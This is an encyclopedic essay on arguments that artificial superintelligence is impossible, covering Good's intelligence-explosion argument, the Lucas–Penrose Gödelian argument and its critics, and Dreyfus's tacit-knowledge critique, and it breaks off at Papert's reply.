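# AItheism: the arguments that artificial superintelligence is impossible

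## What is being denied, and what an impossibility argument must show

An artificial superintelligence would be a machine that far surpasses human beings in all intellectual activities. Some philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists hold that nobody could ever build one, usually because they think no machine could have a mind. The philosopher Luciano Floridi called such people AItheists in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015). He contrasted them with "Singularitarians", who expect and fear superintelligence, and he thought both camps were mistaken.

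Strictly, the AItheist disbelieves in what Floridi calls "true AI", meaning a machine with a mind, like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* or Data in *Star Trek*. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi (2022) treats true AI as another name for artificial general intelligence (AGI). But AGI usually means a machine that matches humans across the whole range of intellectual tasks, whether or not it has any inner life, and much of the confusion about impossibility starts with this difference in meaning.

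"Singularity" also has several meanings, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three in *The Singularity*. In the loose sense, it means technological change so fast that nobody can predict where it leads. In a very strict sense, it means a point at which machine speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers himself uses it to mean a sequence of machines in which each generation designs a more intelligent one, until the result is superintelligence. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), who made the term more widely known, also regarded superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

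### Good's argument

The idea of such a sequence comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already wrote of an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. The version that later writers quote is by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

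1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine. A better designer than any human could therefore design something better than that machine, which means better than itself.
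5. The successor is in the same position, and so is its successor. An "intelligence explosion" follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

I. J. Good left step 4 unstated. Chalmers supplied it, explaining why a machine that is better at design than its makers should also be able to design a machine better than itself.

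The six steps describe what would happen if somebody built the first ultraintelligent machine, but they give no reason to think anybody can. Good had separate reasons for thinking so. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed that engineers begin with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could then probably reach a human baby, and for a little more, "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a better one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. Three years later he thought it more probable than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vinge quotes alongside the argument. Both forecasts were wrong, which counts against Good as a forecaster but does not affect the six steps.

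To close the gap, Chalmers restated the argument with three premises. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that soon afterwards there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that soon after that there will be AI++, or superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. AItheists reject the first premise, though a critic could also accept human-level machines and still doubt that each generation would build a better one.

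### Turing machines, syntax and meaning

They usually argue from what a computer is. In Floridi's summary, any AI is just a computer, every computer is fundamentally a Turing machine, a Turing machine is only a "syntactic engine", and no syntactic engine can have thoughts, knowledge or consciousness.

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of rule-following that Turing devised in the 1930s. It has an endless tape divided into cells, each blank or holding one symbol from a fixed list. A head sits over one cell at a time, and the machine is always in one of a limited number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules fixes what the head writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. For example, two rules are enough to fill a blank tape with 010101 and so on forever. In state A, the machine writes 0, moves right and goes to state B; in state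 B, it writes 1, moves right and goes to state A.

A Turing machine with a longer table of rules can do arithmetic or play chess. Computer scientists generally accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can. So although a data centre has far more speed and memory than a laptop, neither can compute a function that a Turing machine can't. Floridi points out that quantum computers have the same limit.

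The rules pick out symbols by their form alone. Suppose a table turns "2 + 3" into "5", and we then replace every 2, in the table and on the tape, with a drawing of a fish, every 3 with a boot and every 5 with a hat. The machine goes through the same steps as before, but a reader who saw a sum on the first tape now sees a fish, a boot and a hat. Syntax is the arrangement of symbols by form, and semantics, or meaning, is what the symbols stand for. A syntactic engine handles symbols by their form and has no access to what they mean.

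Some links in the chain are stronger than others. It is well-understood mathematics that an ordinary digital computer can do no more than a Turing machine, but the claim that no amount of symbol handling could add up to understanding is a disputed philosophical thesis. The first link is also open to question, because an artificial system need not be a digital computer. Chalmers makes this point in reply to two critics. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus holds that it does not work by following rules on symbols. If either is right, Chalmers answers, engineers might still build something that exploits the same processes. An argument that rules out artificial superintelligence altogether therefore has to cover every kind of device, including those that work the way brains do, and not only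 Turing machines.

### Four strengths of denial

"Superintelligence is impossible" can mean at least four things, and they call for quite different kinds of support.

The claim that superintelligence is impossible can mean that the idea is contradictory. Floridi's example of a contradiction is a happily married bachelor, which we know cannot exist in any universe without having to look. To show that superintelligence is impossible in this sense, a critic would have to derive a contradiction from its definition. Despite his scorn, Floridi does not think anyone can, because he accepts that true AI is logically possible. He adds that this concedes very little, since it is also logically possible that an unknown relative has just died and left you ten million dollars.

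"Impossible" can also mean forbidden by the laws of nature. The singularity in its strictest sense is an example. Suppose that computer speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that machines do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers says this can't happen if current physics is right, or even if energy is finite. But ruling out infinitely many doublings doesn't rule out a machine that is much more intelligent than people, and he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit.

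The brain is the main obstacle to any claim of physical impossibility, because it is a physical object that already has human-level intelligence. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that we will have the capacity to emulate it (simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and that such an emulation would be AI. A critic has to reject one of these three premises. The most radical objection is that something nonphysical, which nobody could copy, helps to drive the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled. Even if he is right, his argument shows only that human-level AI is possible, because a better emulation of a brain is not automatically more intelligent.

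A weaker denial is that superintelligence is possible in principle but out of reach in practice. A search through every setting of 300 on-off switches is out of reach in this way. There are 2<sup>300</sup> settings, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. A computer that tried a billion billion of them each second would need about 2 × 10<sup>72</sup> seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds old. No law forbids any single step, but the whole search would take too long. Floridi puts true AI in this class when he compares it to a calculation that would outlast the universe. His stated reasons are weaker than the comparison, however. He says that we have no idea how to begin engineering true AI and that we understand very little about our own brains. These reasons don't give us an estimate of how long the task would take, which we can calculate for the switches.

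Finally, people may never build superintelligence. Chalmers calls whatever stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems "defeaters", whether a disaster, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. A nuclear war might end the research, or governments might ban it and enforce the ban successfully. Someone who predicts this is making a forecast about human affairs, and could still believe that superintelligence would be fairly easy to build.

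A proof that superintelligence is contradictory would settle the other three questions too, because anything contradictory is also physically impossible, unobtainable and never going to happen. The reverse doesn't hold. Decades of failure may support a forecast that superintelligence will never be built without suggesting that a law of nature forbids it. On the other side of the debate, according to Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, no discernible principle would prevent an AI more intelligent than any person alive. Even if that is true, such a machine could still be too expensive to build.

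### Doubts about present methods

Many critics of AI make none of these claims. They think that current methods will not lead to superintelligence, or even to AGI, but accept that other methods might. Chalmers held this view in 2010. He wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

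Good was a doubter of this sort too. In 1962 he suspected that programming techniques alone might not be enough, and that engineers might have to build networks resembling the brain and train them much as one trains a baby. By 1965 he thought it most likely that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He gave Singularitarians their central argument even though he had little faith in the standard methods of his day. So a critic who argues for AItheism from the failures of current systems, however many there are, must also explain why those failures will carry over to systems of a different design.

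### Minds and performance

The chain from computers to syntactic engines ends with the claim that machines cannot think, know or be conscious. Good's argument does not depend on their doing any of these things. His definition is about intellectual *activities*, and the explosion depends on the machine producing better designs. In 1962 he took up the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. Part of his answer was that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated. That behaviour makes them dangerous whether or not they have motives.

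Chalmers does the same explicitly. He measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, which lets him set aside the argument of the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block that even a working emulation of a brain might have no mind. He says a system whose outputs look superintelligent would transform the world whether or not it has a mind. Floridi, from the opposite camp, also separates behaviour from mind. He calls a phone "no cleverer than a toaster", even though it plays chess better than a chess master.

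To get from minds to superintelligence, then, the AItheist has to add something:

1. No computer can have a mind.
2. At least one intellectual activity requires a mind, in the sense that nothing without one can do it as well as people do.
3. So no computer can surpass people in all intellectual activities.

The conclusion follows, but the second premise is a claim about performance, so tests can count against it in a way that they cannot count against the first. Whenever a machine that supposedly has no mind overtakes people at some activity, that activity drops off the list of candidates. An AItheist can give up the second premise and keep the first, but the remaining thesis about machine minds, though perhaps true, is compatible with everything Singularitarians fear.

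Good's position is a little awkward for both sides. He thought engineers could not ignore meaning, and a large part of his 1965 paper is a theory of how memory and meaning take physical form. He seems to have believed that a machine would need meaning to perform, and that its builders could supply it.

### What the impossibility of AGI would rule out

A proof that AGI is impossible would also show that superintelligence in Good's sense is impossible. A machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities also at least matches humans in all of them, so it would be an AGI.

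The proof depends on the word "all", which also limits what the proof would establish. A machine falls short of AGI if it fails at even one thing. It might never learn to tell whether a friend is hurt or merely tired, for example, and still be far above any human in physics, programming and military planning. This machine is not ultraintelligent by Good's definition, but it might be by Chalmers's, because he compares systems on a single measure of intelligence, and a high enough score in other areas could outweigh the one failure.

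In 1962, Good considered the possibility that machine intelligence had a limit, though he thought it probably had none. Machines below the limit would be "merely fantastically useful". They would retrieve information, translate languages, and write music and poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The limit he imagined was low, with machines showing only a modicum of intelligence in everything they did. A proof that AGI is impossible need not set the limit that low, or at the same level in every field.

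Even if there is something machines can never do, the explosion could still happen. Steps 3 to 5 of Good's argument rely on one skill, designing machines, and Chalmers observes that the argument would work with any ability if having more of it made one correspondingly better at building systems that have it. His example is programming. To rule out the explosion this way, an AItheist would have to show that machines can never design better machines, or can never do something that such design depends on.

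## The argument from mathematical logic: Turing, Lucas and Penrose, 1950 to the 1990s

The most ambitious attempts to prove that computers must fall short of people come from mathematical logic. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a computer can pass for a person in conversation. He then replied to nine objections, including an early form of the argument from logic.

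Some of these objections had little to do with computers: that only an immortal soul can think, that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate, and that people may be telepathic, a possibility Turing took seriously. Others were that a machine would not be conscious, that it could never do some particular thing, such as fall in love, that the nervous system is continuous while a digital computer works in separate steps, and that no set of rules covers everything a person might do. The remaining two, Lady Lovelace's objection and the mathematical objection, have lasted longest as arguments about what computers can achieve.

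### Lady Lovelace's objection

In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She said the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could only do what people knew how to order it to do.

Turing replied that Lovelace's evidence didn't rule out a machine that could originate something. Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, then the Analytical Engine could have done so too.

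Turing then answered two variants of the objection. One was that a machine can never do anything really new, and he replied that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow out of what they had been taught. The other was that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had calculated carelessly, and he thought the critics were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He also described a counterexample to a related claim, a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

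Unpredictability is not the same as originality, since dice are unpredictable too. Turing's better reply is his proposal to make learning machines by writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it. People would have ordered such a machine to learn without working out beforehand everything it would do as a result.

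### The mathematical objection and Gödel's theorem

The mathematical objection starts from limits that logicians have proved. Suppose we describe a machine to a computer that answers yes-or-no questions, and ask whether that machine will ever answer "yes" to anything. For any such computer, there is a description for which it will answer wrongly or never answer. Critics concluded that people have a power that computers lack.

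Turing pointed out that the critics had merely asserted that human intellect has no such limit. He added that people give plenty of wrong answers too, so knowing that a machine's answer must be wrong is little reason to feel superior. And the error shows a limit of only one machine; another may be able to answer the question.

Later versions of the objection mostly use a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof so precise that a computer could check every step. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem then runs as follows:

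If a formal system F is consistent, contains enough arithmetic, and has theorems that a machine could list, then there is a sentence G(F) in the language of F that F cannot prove.

Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction, is more than enough arithmetic. From here on, F is any listable system that contains PA.

To construct G(F), Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. G(F) is the sentence "no number codes a proof in F of the sentence with code number g", where g is the code number of G(F) itself. If F proved G(F), some number would code that proof, and F could verify this by calculation. F would then prove that such a number exists, so it would prove both G(F) and its negation. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is true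 because it amounts to the statement that F does not prove it.

We can also write "F is consistent" as a sentence of arithmetic, Con(F), which means that no number codes a proof in F of 0 = 1. As the logician Solomon Feferman (1995) explains in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, PA can prove "if Con(F), then G(F)" by formalising the reasoning in the last paragraph. This implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. If it could prove Con(F), it could also prove G(F).

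### An example with two machines

A machine can list the theorems of PA by going through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, checking whether each is a correct proof, and printing the last line of every proof it finds. It will eventually print 2 + 2 = 4 and the theorem that there is no largest prime number. But if PA is consistent, it will never print Con(PA) or G(PA).

We have good reason to think PA is consistent, because its axioms seem true of the whole numbers and its rules lead only from truths to truths. So we add Con(PA) as an axiom, call the larger system PA⁺, and build a machine that lists its theorems. The machine can print Con(PA) because it is an axiom. It can also prove "if Con(PA), then G(PA)", so it will print G(PA) as well.

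Yet PA⁺ has its own Gödel sentence, G(PA⁺), which is about proofs in PA⁺, including those that use the new axiom. The PA⁺ machine will never print G(PA⁺). We could add Con(PA⁺) as a further axiom, but the resulting system would have another unprovable sentence. Even a machine programmed to keep adding such axioms forever follows a finite program, so Gödel's theorem applies to it too.

Adding these axioms is not always safe. Feferman considers PA together with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This system is consistent, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. But adding a statement that the system is consistent produces a contradiction, because it implies that PA, which is part of the system, is consistent too. So knowing that a system is consistent is not enough to extend it safely in this way.

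### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, thought Gödel's theorem proved that minds are not machines. His argument has five steps:

1. A machine has a finite number of types of operation and starting assumptions. We can therefore represent everything it does as proofs in some formal system F.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce G(F) as true.
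3. A person standing outside F can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine can't, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.
5. The same reasoning works against any machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas compared the dispute to a game. His opponent, who believes that the mind is a machine, has to specify which machine it is, and Lucas finds the sentence that this machine cannot produce. The opponent may offer a better machine, as when we replaced the PA machine with the PA⁺ machine, but Lucas can find a new sentence for that one. This was his answer to Turing. He argued that he did not have to defeat all machines at once, because a machine that equalled the mind would have to be some particular machine, and he could defeat any particular one.

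He also did not think that randomness would help. A machine that chooses at random among permissible steps is still limited to those steps, and one whose output is entirely random imitates intelligence poorly.

### What a person can actually prove

The weak point is step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if F is consistent*, then G(F) is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G(F) is true, a person must also know that F is consistent. The argument therefore requires people to know that they are consistent, which no consistent machine could prove about itself.

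In the example, we did have grounds for thinking PA consistent. But PA doesn't capture everything people can prove, and Lucas's opponent means a system that does. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, notes that such a system might be as complex as the brain. If someone showed us such a system, F, we might have no idea whether it was consistent. We could prove "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true" but not G(F) itself, as we should expect if F did capture our reasoning.

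In a review of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995) accuses Lucas of confusing the ordinary claim that mathematicians' methods are consistent with the immensely complicated formula we would get by turning those methods into a formal system and applying Gödel's theorem. A mathematician might be confident of the ordinary claim and have no way of recognising that the formula expresses the same thing.

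Lucas had anticipated an objection about consistency, partly because Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. He replied that an inconsistent formal system proves every sentence, whereas people don't assert just anything. When they discover a contradiction, they drop one of the claims that led to it. He called people "fallible" rather than inconsistent, and argued that they could reasonably assert their own consistency on informal grounds, without a formal proof.

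This is a good answer to the suggestion that people are like a system that proves everything. But it doesn't show that human reasoning contains no hidden contradiction, and we could give a machine the same resolution to correct mistakes. Putnam observes that a program can also retract its assertions, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs. The theorem is about a list from which nothing is ever removed. If a program retracts some of its assertions, the full list of what it has ever asserted may be inconsistent, and there may be no mechanical way to list only the assertions it will never retract.

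In *Satan stultified*, a later reply to the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, Lucas accepted as "entirely valid" the point that the argument cannot be purely mathematical. It also needs philosophical premises about what machines and minds are. Lucas thought the premises about machines were fairly easy to make exact, but those about minds were intuitive and vague. One of the premises about minds, on which the argument depends, is that we know we are consistent.

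Gödel himself was more cautious. In a 1951 lecture quoted by Feferman, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whole-number solutions to equations. If the mind is equivalent to a consistent machine of the relevant kind, that machine's Gödel sentence yields a problem that no human can solve. Lucas has to rule out this possibility, but the theorem does not exclude it.

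### Penrose's versions

Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), this time using Turing machines directly. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on his own paper, Lucas (2003) agreed that a theorem about Turing machines is easier to prove and applies more naturally to machines.

We can number all the computations that take one number as input, and write C<sub>q</sub>(n) for computation q on input n. Suppose a procedure A stops on the pair (q, n) only if C<sub>q</sub>(n) never stops, so that whenever A stops, we know that C<sub>q</sub>(n) runs forever. Running A on pairs of the form (n, n) is itself a computation with one input, so it has some number k in the list, and A on (k, k) is the same computation as C<sub>k</sub>(k). If this computation stopped, then by our assumption about A it would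 never stop, which is a contradiction. So we know that C<sub>k</sub>(k) runs forever, but A can't be used to show this, because it never stops on (k, k).

The proof assumes that A is sound, meaning that it never certifies a falsehood. Penrose therefore concluded that mathematicians do not establish mathematical truth by an algorithm they could know to be sound. Chalmers and Putnam both accept this, but do not think it rules out a computer reproducing human mathematics, because people might be following a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

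Penrose tried to close this gap in 1994. He argued that if a formal system captured our mathematical reasoning, we would see that its axioms were true and its rules valid, since we could hardly rely on rules that seemed dubious to us. Chalmers objects that a simulation of a brain would not look like a list of axioms and rules. We could translate it into that form, but the resulting rules might be as complicated as the whole simulation. Putnam argues that we could write down a program as long as the New York telephone book and still not understand it well enough to say whether it would produce only correct proofs.

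Penrose (1996) answered that such an algorithm was very unlikely to exist. It would have to handle mathematics far beyond the usual axioms of set theory, and natural selection could hardly have favoured this ability in our remote ancestors. He thought it more likely that selection had favoured a general ability to understand, which computation could not reproduce. He also argued that engineers would know the procedures they had used to train a mathematical robot, even if the finished robot was unimaginably complicated. From those procedures, they could in principle construct the formal system behind its mathematics.

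Penrose's appeal to evolution does not show that no computation could provide a general ability to reason. If such an ability helped our ancestors, it could also have made advanced mathematics possible later. Penrose also conceded that a sound algorithm whose soundness people could never recognise was not "an entirely illogical possibility", so at this point he was defending a judgement of plausibility rather than a mathematical proof.

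### The argument from "I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which Chalmers considers much better and thinks most commentators missed. It does not require anyone to inspect F and find it sound. In outline, it runs:

1. Suppose that F captures all my methods of mathematical proof, or "I am F" for short.
2. I trust my methods, so on this supposition F is sound. Let F′ be F with the added statement "I am F". Then F′ is sound too, because the added statement is true.
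3. So, on the same supposition, G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I have just reached G(F′) using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F, which is all that F′ contains.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same goes for any other formal system.

Chalmers locates the error in my certainty that I am sound. Adapting a result by the logician Martin Löb, and crediting the suggestion to Daryl McCullough, he shows that such certainty leads to contradiction even if the reasoner is not a computer. The proof uses a sentence S, "I do not believe S", where "believe" means to hold with complete certainty. Suppose a reasoner can do basic arithmetic, knows that it can draw simple inferences, and knows what it believes. If it believed S, it would believe both that it believed S and that it didn't, which is a contradiction. The reasoner can work this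 out, so if it is also certain that it never believes contradictions, it concludes that it doesn't believe S. That conclusion is S itself, so the reasoner now believes S and has contradicted itself.

Penrose replied that the paradox comes from letting the reasoner make assertions about anything. He restricted its mathematical assertions to sentences stating that a particular computation never stops. "I do not believe S" is not of this form, so the paradox does not arise. He described an imaginary system that can, without inconsistency, assert exactly the true sentences of this kind and recognise, in its internal reflections, that it never gets one wrong.

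The restriction avoids Chalmers's paradox, but it brings back the earlier difficulty. F is consistent if and only if a search for a proof of 0 = 1 in F never stops. A consistent machine that lists the theorems of F cannot prove from within F that the search never stops. So we still have to ask whether people know that all their own methods are sound. Penrose's imaginary system cannot help answer this, because he stipulates that it is always right.

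Penrose defends human soundness by appealing to an ideal standard of proof. He accepts that mathematicians make errors, but says they can use this standard to correct them, and that to doubt it is to attack the basis of science. Putnam replies that an account of ideal mathematics does not describe what any actual brain does. Even if the ideal were flawless, that would not show that people reliably attain it.

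### What would follow if the argument were sound

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that if Lucas were right, no computer could have all the cognitive abilities of a human being. That would rule out a computer that met Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but not one that outperformed every mathematician at nearly everything mathematicians do.

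Lucas himself grants that machines may outdo human minds in nearly all respects, and he calls the question on which they fail "niggling, even trivial". He also thinks that someone could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and claims only that no single machine could simulate all of it.

The PA machine's weakness would matter little to a scientist. According to Feferman, logicians have shown that relatively weak systems are enough for most everyday mathematics, and all the mathematics used in science apparently fits into a system whose consistency can be reduced to that of PA. A machine with those axioms and a fast way of finding useful proofs could therefore do a great deal of valuable mathematics without proving Con(PA). The search through every string in our example would be too slow for this, but the incompleteness theorem doesn't limit how quickly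 a better method could find the proofs that do exist.

A person would also find it hard to exploit the weakness by Lucas's method in practice. They would have to know the machine's program, know that the program was consistent, and work out its Gödel sentence. If the program were as long as Putnam's telephone book, even checking its consistency might be humanly impossible. If somebody did establish the sentence, engineers could give it to another machine as an axiom.

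Penrose makes a much stronger practical claim, that a computer without genuine understanding would usually give itself away under sensitive enough questioning. He doesn't believe that a computer-controlled robot could hold an easy, intelligent conversation. The philosopher Tim Maudlin had objected that everything a person says in a lifetime is finite, so some program could reproduce it. Penrose replied that a program that stored an answer to every possible sequence of questions would need an exponentially larger memory than the person. Such a table would be impractical, but a program can calculate its answers instead of looking them up, and we can't infer from Gödel's theorem how well it could do so in a finite conversation.

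The argument also does not cover artificial minds that are not computers, such as devices built on the non-computable physics that Penrose hopes for. Lucas accepted that a complex enough artefact might become unpredictable from its parts and answer the Gödel question correctly. He would then refuse to call it a machine and say that its makers had created a mind out of valves and relays, much as parents create one by having a child.

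## The argument from tacit knowledge: Dreyfus from 1965, Denning in 2026

Lucas allowed that machines might outdo people at nearly everything except one trivial kind of question. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought they would fail even at ordinary activities, such as understanding a sentence, recognising a face or seeing which facts matter. People can't fully explain how they do these things. This know-how is called tacit knowledge, and critics from Dreyfus onwards have argued that computers can't have it because nobody can write it down for them.

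Hubert Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. RAND recruited Hubert to evaluate its new AI programme, led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (Brey, 2001). His scathing report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

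### Programs made of symbols and rules

The researchers he had in mind wrote programs that represented problems in symbols and applied explicit rules to them. The Logic Theorist, by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. It used heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing what to try next. In 1957, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

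By 1965, Dreyfus saw the same pattern in every branch of AI research, with early success on simple tasks followed by very little progress. Five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation, but no program could reliably choose the right word for its context. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960.

He traced these failures to a difference between how people and programs work, and illustrated it with a chess player thinking aloud. The player first notices that an enemy rook is undefended, and only then goes through the possible moves one by one. Dreyfus called the first stage "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". Programs counted out too, but he thought zeroing in depended on a vague awareness of the whole board, like our awareness of a ticking clock that we notice only when it stops. He argued that programs had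 nothing like this awareness and that, unlike people, they also couldn't tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones, or leave a meaning ambiguous until the situation required a more exact one.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

In the best-known line of the 1965 paper, Dreyfus replied to Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who had edited an anthology of AI research. They claimed that the field was making progress, which they defined as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus answered that, by this definition, the first person to climb a tree had made progress towards flying to the moon. In later retellings, the climber is often a monkey.

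The tree-climbing comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every improvement brings a method closer to success. But we know that climbing trees won't get us to the moon because we know how tall trees grow and how far away the moon is. Nobody had similar measurements for intelligence, so Dreyfus had to infer from a few years of slow progress that the researchers' methods had a similar limit. He also pointed out that people had since touched the moon and made gold from lead, by methods that no tree-climber or alchemist would have found by carrying on as before, so his examples don't suggest that the goal itself is unreachable.

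### The four assumptions

Seven years later, in *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) asked why researchers were still so optimistic. He attributed their optimism to four assumptions that they treated as axioms but he considered doubtful hypotheses.

The biological assumption is that the brain works with something like on/off switches. A neuron either fires or doesn't, so it looks like a binary digit. Dreyfus replied that we can't conclude the brain is digital until we know what carries the information. If it is the rate of firing, which can vary continuously, then the brain is an analogue device, more like a slide rule than a digital computer. And even if the brain were digital, it might be a mass of randomly connected neurons with no program of rules to discover.

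According to the psychological assumption, the mind follows formal rules on bits of information, perhaps unconsciously. Dreyfus thought this idea drew its appeal from two meanings of "information". In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, a bit records a choice between two equally likely alternatives, and a page of nonsense may contain as many bits as a page of sense. People deal with information in the everyday sense, but it doesn't follow that they process bits. Equations that describe what something does also don't show that it is calculating, since the planets stay in their orbits without solving differential equations.

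Newell and Simon had some evidence for the assumption. They had compared the steps of their General Problem Solver, a program that tries to reduce the difference between a starting point and a goal, with the remarks of a person working on the same logic problem. The two matched with five exceptions. In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus complained that they acknowledged the exceptions but never explained them, and that where the person reported no matching step, they supposed an unconscious one had taken place.

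The epistemological assumption is weaker, and matters more for AI. On this assumption, people may not follow rules, but rules can still express what they know, so a computer could behave the same way by following them. Dreyfus gave the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by shifting his weight. We can describe his success by saying that he rides along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of his speed. This formula describes what he achieves, but not how. Dreyfus also denied that a timeless formula like this could produce skilled behaviour from moment to moment, because a rider has to act in a particular situation, which the formula leaves out.

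Finally, the ontological assumption is that the world consists of independent facts that programmers could list for a computer. Dreyfus thought that people instead encounter things as already connected and meaningful. In an example from his 1965 paper, a program for betting on horses could consider each horse's age, jockey and past results, but the result may depend on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod or its jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every possibly relevant fact would never finish, and one that ignored some of them might miss the one that mattered. Later biological arguments about the open-ended uses of objects start from a similar difficulty.

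### A rule that needs further rules

A simple rule for playing chess can quickly grow. Suppose we tell a program to move any piece that is in danger. It needs a second rule to define danger, so we try "a piece is in danger if an enemy piece can capture it". But if an enemy queen captures a pawn that another pawn protects, the other pawn will capture the queen, and few players would make that trade. So we add an exception for pieces that a less valuable piece defends.

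The exception has exceptions too. The defending pawn may be unable to recapture because moving it would expose its king to check. Even if it can recapture, the opponent may willingly give up a queen to force checkmate. We then need rules for recognising forced checkmates, and these depend partly on which pieces the players can safely capture, which is what we were trying to define. Dreyfus concluded that a sufficiently refined definition would be circular. A human player avoids this by making "danger" only as precise as the position requires.

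Dreyfus also found an endless regress in planning. Newell, Shaw and Simon had sorted twelve logical operations into eight essential and four inessential ones to help their program plan. A program that did this sorting itself would need a rule for what is essential, and a program that found that rule would need a rule too. Dreyfus thought the regress could stop only where a person made the distinction.

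The circle does show that we are unlikely to get a complete definition of danger. But a chess program can do without one if it uses a crude definition and corrects the resulting mistakes by searching many moves ahead. IBM's Deep Blue relied heavily on such searches when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Dreyfus had admitted that in a finite game like chess his objection was only practical. The objection is harder to overcome in everyday life, where there is no list of legal moves to search.

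### Papert's reply and the chess game

The most detailed reply came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Dreyfus then taught. In the memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of not understanding the programs he criticised. Some of the memo is abuse, but several of its objections are serious.

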